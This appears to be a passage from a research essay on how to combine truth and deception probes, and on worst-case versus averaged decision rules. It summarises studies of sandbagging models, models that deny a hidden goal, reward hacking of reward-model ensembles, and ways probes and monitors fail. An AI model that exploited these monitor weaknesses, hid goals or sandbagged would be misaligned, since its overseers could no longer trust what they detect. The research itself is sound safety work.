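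The tests covered methods that use no labels, such as CCS, and methods trained on labels from a much easier task. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that had not been further trained as assistants.

The test for prominent features used GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Each prompt showed one correct and one incorrect solution, and the method had to pick the correct one. In one version, the prompt also attributed the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random, to a professor, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. Probes C and D make the same kind of error that the professor's opinion caused.

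Canavan and colleagues hoped that an ensemble would help, because at least one of many predictors might be correct. They took either 128 or 256 predictors, using random directions in the activations or the directions along which the differences within contrast pairs vary most, which principal component analysis (PCA) finds. Each ensemble's score was a weighted sum, and they tried two ways to set the weights:

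- Consensus: add the probes one at a time, with a weight of 1 if the probe agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples and −1 otherwise.
- Easy labels: give more weight to probes with a higher AUROC on an easy labelled task, which was to say whether one number is larger than another.

With easy-label weights, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. The weakness of consensus weights is that if most probes follow the professor, the ensemble will too. Because the professor's answer is random, a lone probe that tracks the right answer would agree with that majority about half the time, so even the sign of its weight would be nearly random.

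Ensembling helped in some cases. On the political statements described earlier, every method except the PCA ensembles tracked political leaning more closely than factual correctness. But the PCA ensembles did not reliably solve the problem across the datasets, and rescaling the probes to equal variance worsened results on the professor test.

All these ensembles were weighted sums, so the results don't show how a worst-case rule would perform. A worst-case rule suits the hope that one predictor is correct better than an average does. But with 128 random directions, at least one would give a low score to almost any true statement, and the company would hold nearly every update. A worst-case rule therefore needs a much shorter list, and the question is again how to shorten it without dropping the right probe.

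The test with unbalanced training data is closer to the company's situation, because most of its past updates were safe. The data were sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran harmful software. When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, only the probe fitted to easy labels had an AUROC above 0.75, and it reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. On the maths problems, CCS and PCA probes got worse when all the training solutions were correct but did as well or better when all were incorrect, which surprised the researchers.

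Canavan and colleagues tested questions without a factual answer by mixing maths solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and value judgements scores in between. Their measure is near 1 for such a method and 0.5 for one that scores both kinds of claim the same way. Only methods with access to the correct labels reached 0.6, although some of the others ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8.

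High scores from every candidate don't show that the claim has a factual answer. If a company asks whether an update improves its product, its probes could all give 0.95, and no decision rule would reveal a problem. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed until they cause serious damage, because people most want these methods where they have no labels to test them with.

### Adding specialist probes

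Adding probes for particular dangers can make a set more likely to contain an objector. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes to detect deception in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, mostly to learn which design choices matter. For each probe, they gave Gemma 2 9B two prompts, one asking for honesty and the other for deception, each followed by the same factual statement. The probe learned to tell from the model's activations which prompt the model had received. The choice of prompts explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7 percent for the choice of layer and 2.5 percent for the choice of facts.

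Sixteen of the prompt pairs described particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or forgery. Across ten test datasets, the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The single probe that did best on a separate sample reached 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Choosing the best specialist for each dataset gave 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the standard probe. The second gain partly reflects hindsight, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each specialist by its results on the same data. When they split the data in half, the best specialist on one half was also the best on the other in 45 percent of cases, compared with the 6 percent expected by chance.

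They suggest combining specialists but did not test any combination. In their results, the sixteen specialists formed only four groups when sorted by similarity of scores, and two of those groups contained six probes each. A company that weighted all sixteen equally would give three quarters of the weight to those two groups. The probe for counterfeiting formed a group of its own and would get about 6 percent, so it would rarely change the average much when it disagreed with the others.

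Under a worst-case rule, any single probe could block an update, even if it is wrong. In one test, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson was instructed to play down problems but answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe specialized for outright lies correctly scored it as honest. Adding the specialized probe to the set would not remove the false alarm, because the standard probe would still flag the answer. The company using the probes would have to replace the standard one.

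Harmless habits of speech can set off several probes at once. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which one team trained models and another tried to find the ones hiding their abilities. The first team taught a harmless model to overuse double negatives and to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, because it had seen deception probes react to these habits before. The probes fired on both. The second team could see the cause but found no clean way to correct the scores. Specialists built in the same way may well react to the same habits. If they do, raising the number of votes needed to block an action would not help much.

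A single probe with much more training data might make specialist probes less necessary. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, each labelled by whether the model had stated something it believed to be false. They tested the probes on AI agents that were secretly carrying out a second task. In one set of scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. Performance was still improving when the probes had used all the training data.

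Each of their probes used activations from six layers of the model. The two simpler designs fitted a separate probe to each layer and averaged the scores. They would have left out any layer whose probe had barely learned anything, but every layer passed. The two more complex designs read all six layers together and learned from the labels how to combine them. On most of the larger models, the four designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. On the largest, Kimi K3, the two joint designs had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 and 0.94 for the averages. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not try using only the layer with the most suspicious score, so their results don't test maxmin. They do suggest that where labels exist, learning how to combine layers can work better than fixing the combination in advance.

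Their most relevant result for probes C and D concerns models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two such models can give the same denial, which is a lie from one and true from the other. A person reading the text could not distinguish the two, and neither could a probe that tracked only what a human would say, but one of the joint probes separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. AUROCs ranged from 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the eight models, and the worst was 0.63. Comparing the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying a lie worked about as well on average.

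In the longer set of scenarios, the probes still raised too many false alarms until the researchers asked the model specifically about a hidden side task. An operator might not know to ask about one. These probes also depend on what the model believes, so neither they nor the deception specialists can be expected to catch its honest mistakes.

### Direct comparisons of the worst case and the average

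The experiments that come closest to comparing maxmin with averaging use reward models. A reward model learns from people's choices how to score answers, and developers then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. After a while, the scores often keep rising while the answers get worse, because the language model has learned to exploit errors in the reward model.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether several reward models would do better than one. A large reward model stood in for the truth and labelled pairs of answers. The researchers trained five smaller ones on those labels, changing only the random seed, and combined their scores in three ways:

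- mean: the average of the five scores
- worst case: the lowest of the five scores
- uncertainty-weighted: the average minus λ times the variance of the five scores

Suppose four models correctly give an answer a score of 2 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 9. The mean is 3.4, the worst case is 2, and the uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5 is about −0.5. If all five mistakenly give it 9, every method returns 9. Coste and colleagues state that the worst case protects against overestimation as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the reward.

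In one test, they generated up to 12,500 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest combined score. With clean labels, all three methods improved the final quality by about 30 percent over a single reward model. When they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, the improvement was about 75 percent, but quality eventually began to fall under the mean, though not under the two cautious methods. When they instead trained the language model on the scores, the cautious methods reduced the fall in quality, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the answers noticeably worse.

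These results favour caution partly because of the experiment's design. The wrong labels were random, so the data contained no misconception shared by all the human raters, and the five models had little reason to make the same mistake about the same answer. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models do make shared mistakes. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and better still when their members had been pretrained separately instead of only fine-tuned separately. But some forms of reward hacking persisted in every ensemble because all the members made similar errors. This suggests that fitting many truth probes to one model adds less variety than fitting them to separately trained models.

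More recent work has clarified how the methods are related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

- combined score = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

Here r is the score from each model, and a smaller β means more caution. The result approaches the worst case as β approaches 0 and the mean as β grows. For large β, keeping only the leading correction to the mean gives the uncertainty-weighted score. Intermediate values of β give degrees of caution between averaging and maxmin. For the original update at L = 1, installing is worth 0.90 under probe A and −0.40 under probe B. With equal weights, the formula gives about 0.05 at β = 1, so the company installs, and about −0.33 at β = 0.1, so it holds. But if all the candidates give the same value, the formula returns that value for every β, so lowering β cannot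 correct an error they all share.

Searching for high scores makes shared errors worse. Afrin and Shihab studied a system that generates K answers and picks the one with the highest average score. They proved that, in expectation, this score exceeds the answer's true quality by at most a fixed offset plus √(2v log K), where v limits the spread of the average error. Going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises the second term by 73 percent. An AI system that drafts many versions of an update and submits the one with the highest probe scores would be doing the same kind of search, even if nobody intended it to look for the probes' errors.

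Researchers still use both approaches. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) follows Coste and colleagues in taking the lowest estimate from an ensemble. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies a worst-case rule to a single reward model and compares this method with averaging five models that differ only in random seed. That comparison changes both the rule and the number of models, so it can't show which rule works better with the same candidates.

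### What the impossibility theorem rules out

A stronger doubt is whether any amount of training could guarantee an honest source. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study a system that answers questions and an evaluator that rewards it. They call an agent honest if it always reports the value it considers most probable. An evaluation simulator is an agent that instead gives the answer the evaluator would judge correct. Their main theorem says that a training strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent if:

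- The training objective rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator never makes a mistake in the situations used for training.
- The evaluator does make a mistake in at least one other situation.
- The strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, meaning agents that behave optimally in every training situation.

Indifference here means that, for all the developers know, the training could produce any of those agents. The theorem also assumes that each question asks for the value of one variable, that the developers and the agent recognize the same variables, and that the agent is right about what it observes directly. The objective can depend only on things the developers can observe.

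The proof compares two goals, saying what is true and saying what the evaluator believes. As long as the evaluator is right, both goals lead to the same answers, so training cannot favour either. Outside training, they lead to different answers wherever the evaluator is wrong. The theorem shows only that training may produce the simulator, not how likely this is.

Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger result for evaluators that make learnable mistakes during training, meaning mistakes that an agent could predict from the information it has. Every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator. This result holds for almost all environments that meet some extra conditions, one of which is that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward.

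Both theorems concern training based only on behaviour, so neither shows that a truth probe is impossible. The researchers mention using a model's internals to provide feedback as future work. Still, a probe fitted to human labels has the same ambiguity if all the labels are correct, as with the perfect aliasing in Jayabahu's game. The theorem therefore gives the company a reason to expect a probe like C or D among its candidates, but no reason to think that a better one is missing, because the honest agent also passes every test in training.

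Developers can avoid the theorem's conclusion by breaking one of its conditions. They could use a method that favours honest agents for some reason other than their answers, or train on situations where the evaluator alone would be wrong but someone has found the truth another way.

### A test that would separate the rules

None of these experiments shows which rule the company should use. Canavan and colleagues had trusted labels but tested only weighted sums, and Coste and colleagues compared the rules on reward models without assigning a cost to each kind of mistake. A direct test would start with a fixed set of candidate probes that agree on easy claims. The researchers would run the probes on many new claims, select those on which the probes disagree, and obtain trusted labels for them. They would set the cost ratio before seeing the labels, then calculate each rule's total cost.

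Suppose the researchers find 200 updates that probe A scores at 0.95 and probe B at 0.30. At L = 1, averaging with equal weights favours installing them all, and maxmin favours holding them all. If 120 are safe, installing gains 120 and loses 80, so averaging does better by 40. If only 80 are safe, maxmin does better by 40. This comparison requires a cost ratio between 0.43 and 1.67, because the two rules agree about these scores outside that range.

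The test needs a fair number of disputed claims. If 60 percent of 200 updates are safe, the result is about 2.8 standard errors above the break-even point of one half, which is fairly convincing. The same percentage of 50 updates is only 1.4 standard errors above it. The result also applies only to similar disputes, since other probes could disagree for different reasons.

The labels must not come from the kind of judgement the probes may be copying. Labels based on an engineer's opinion would favour probe D even when the engineer is wrong. Better labels could come from faults the researchers plant, or from running each update on an isolated server and recording what it does. Planted faults are easier to label but may differ from the ones an attacker would hide.

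The researchers cannot find errors that all the candidates share by labeling only disputed claims, so they would also have to label a random sample of the claims that every probe scores as safe. If all 300 claims in such a sample are true, the rate of false ones is probably below about 1 percent. That is low enough to justify installing at L = 50, where the company can accept an almost 2 percent chance of harm. At L = 1,000, it can accept only a 0.1 percent chance, so the researchers would need a sample of about 3,000 claims, all of them true.
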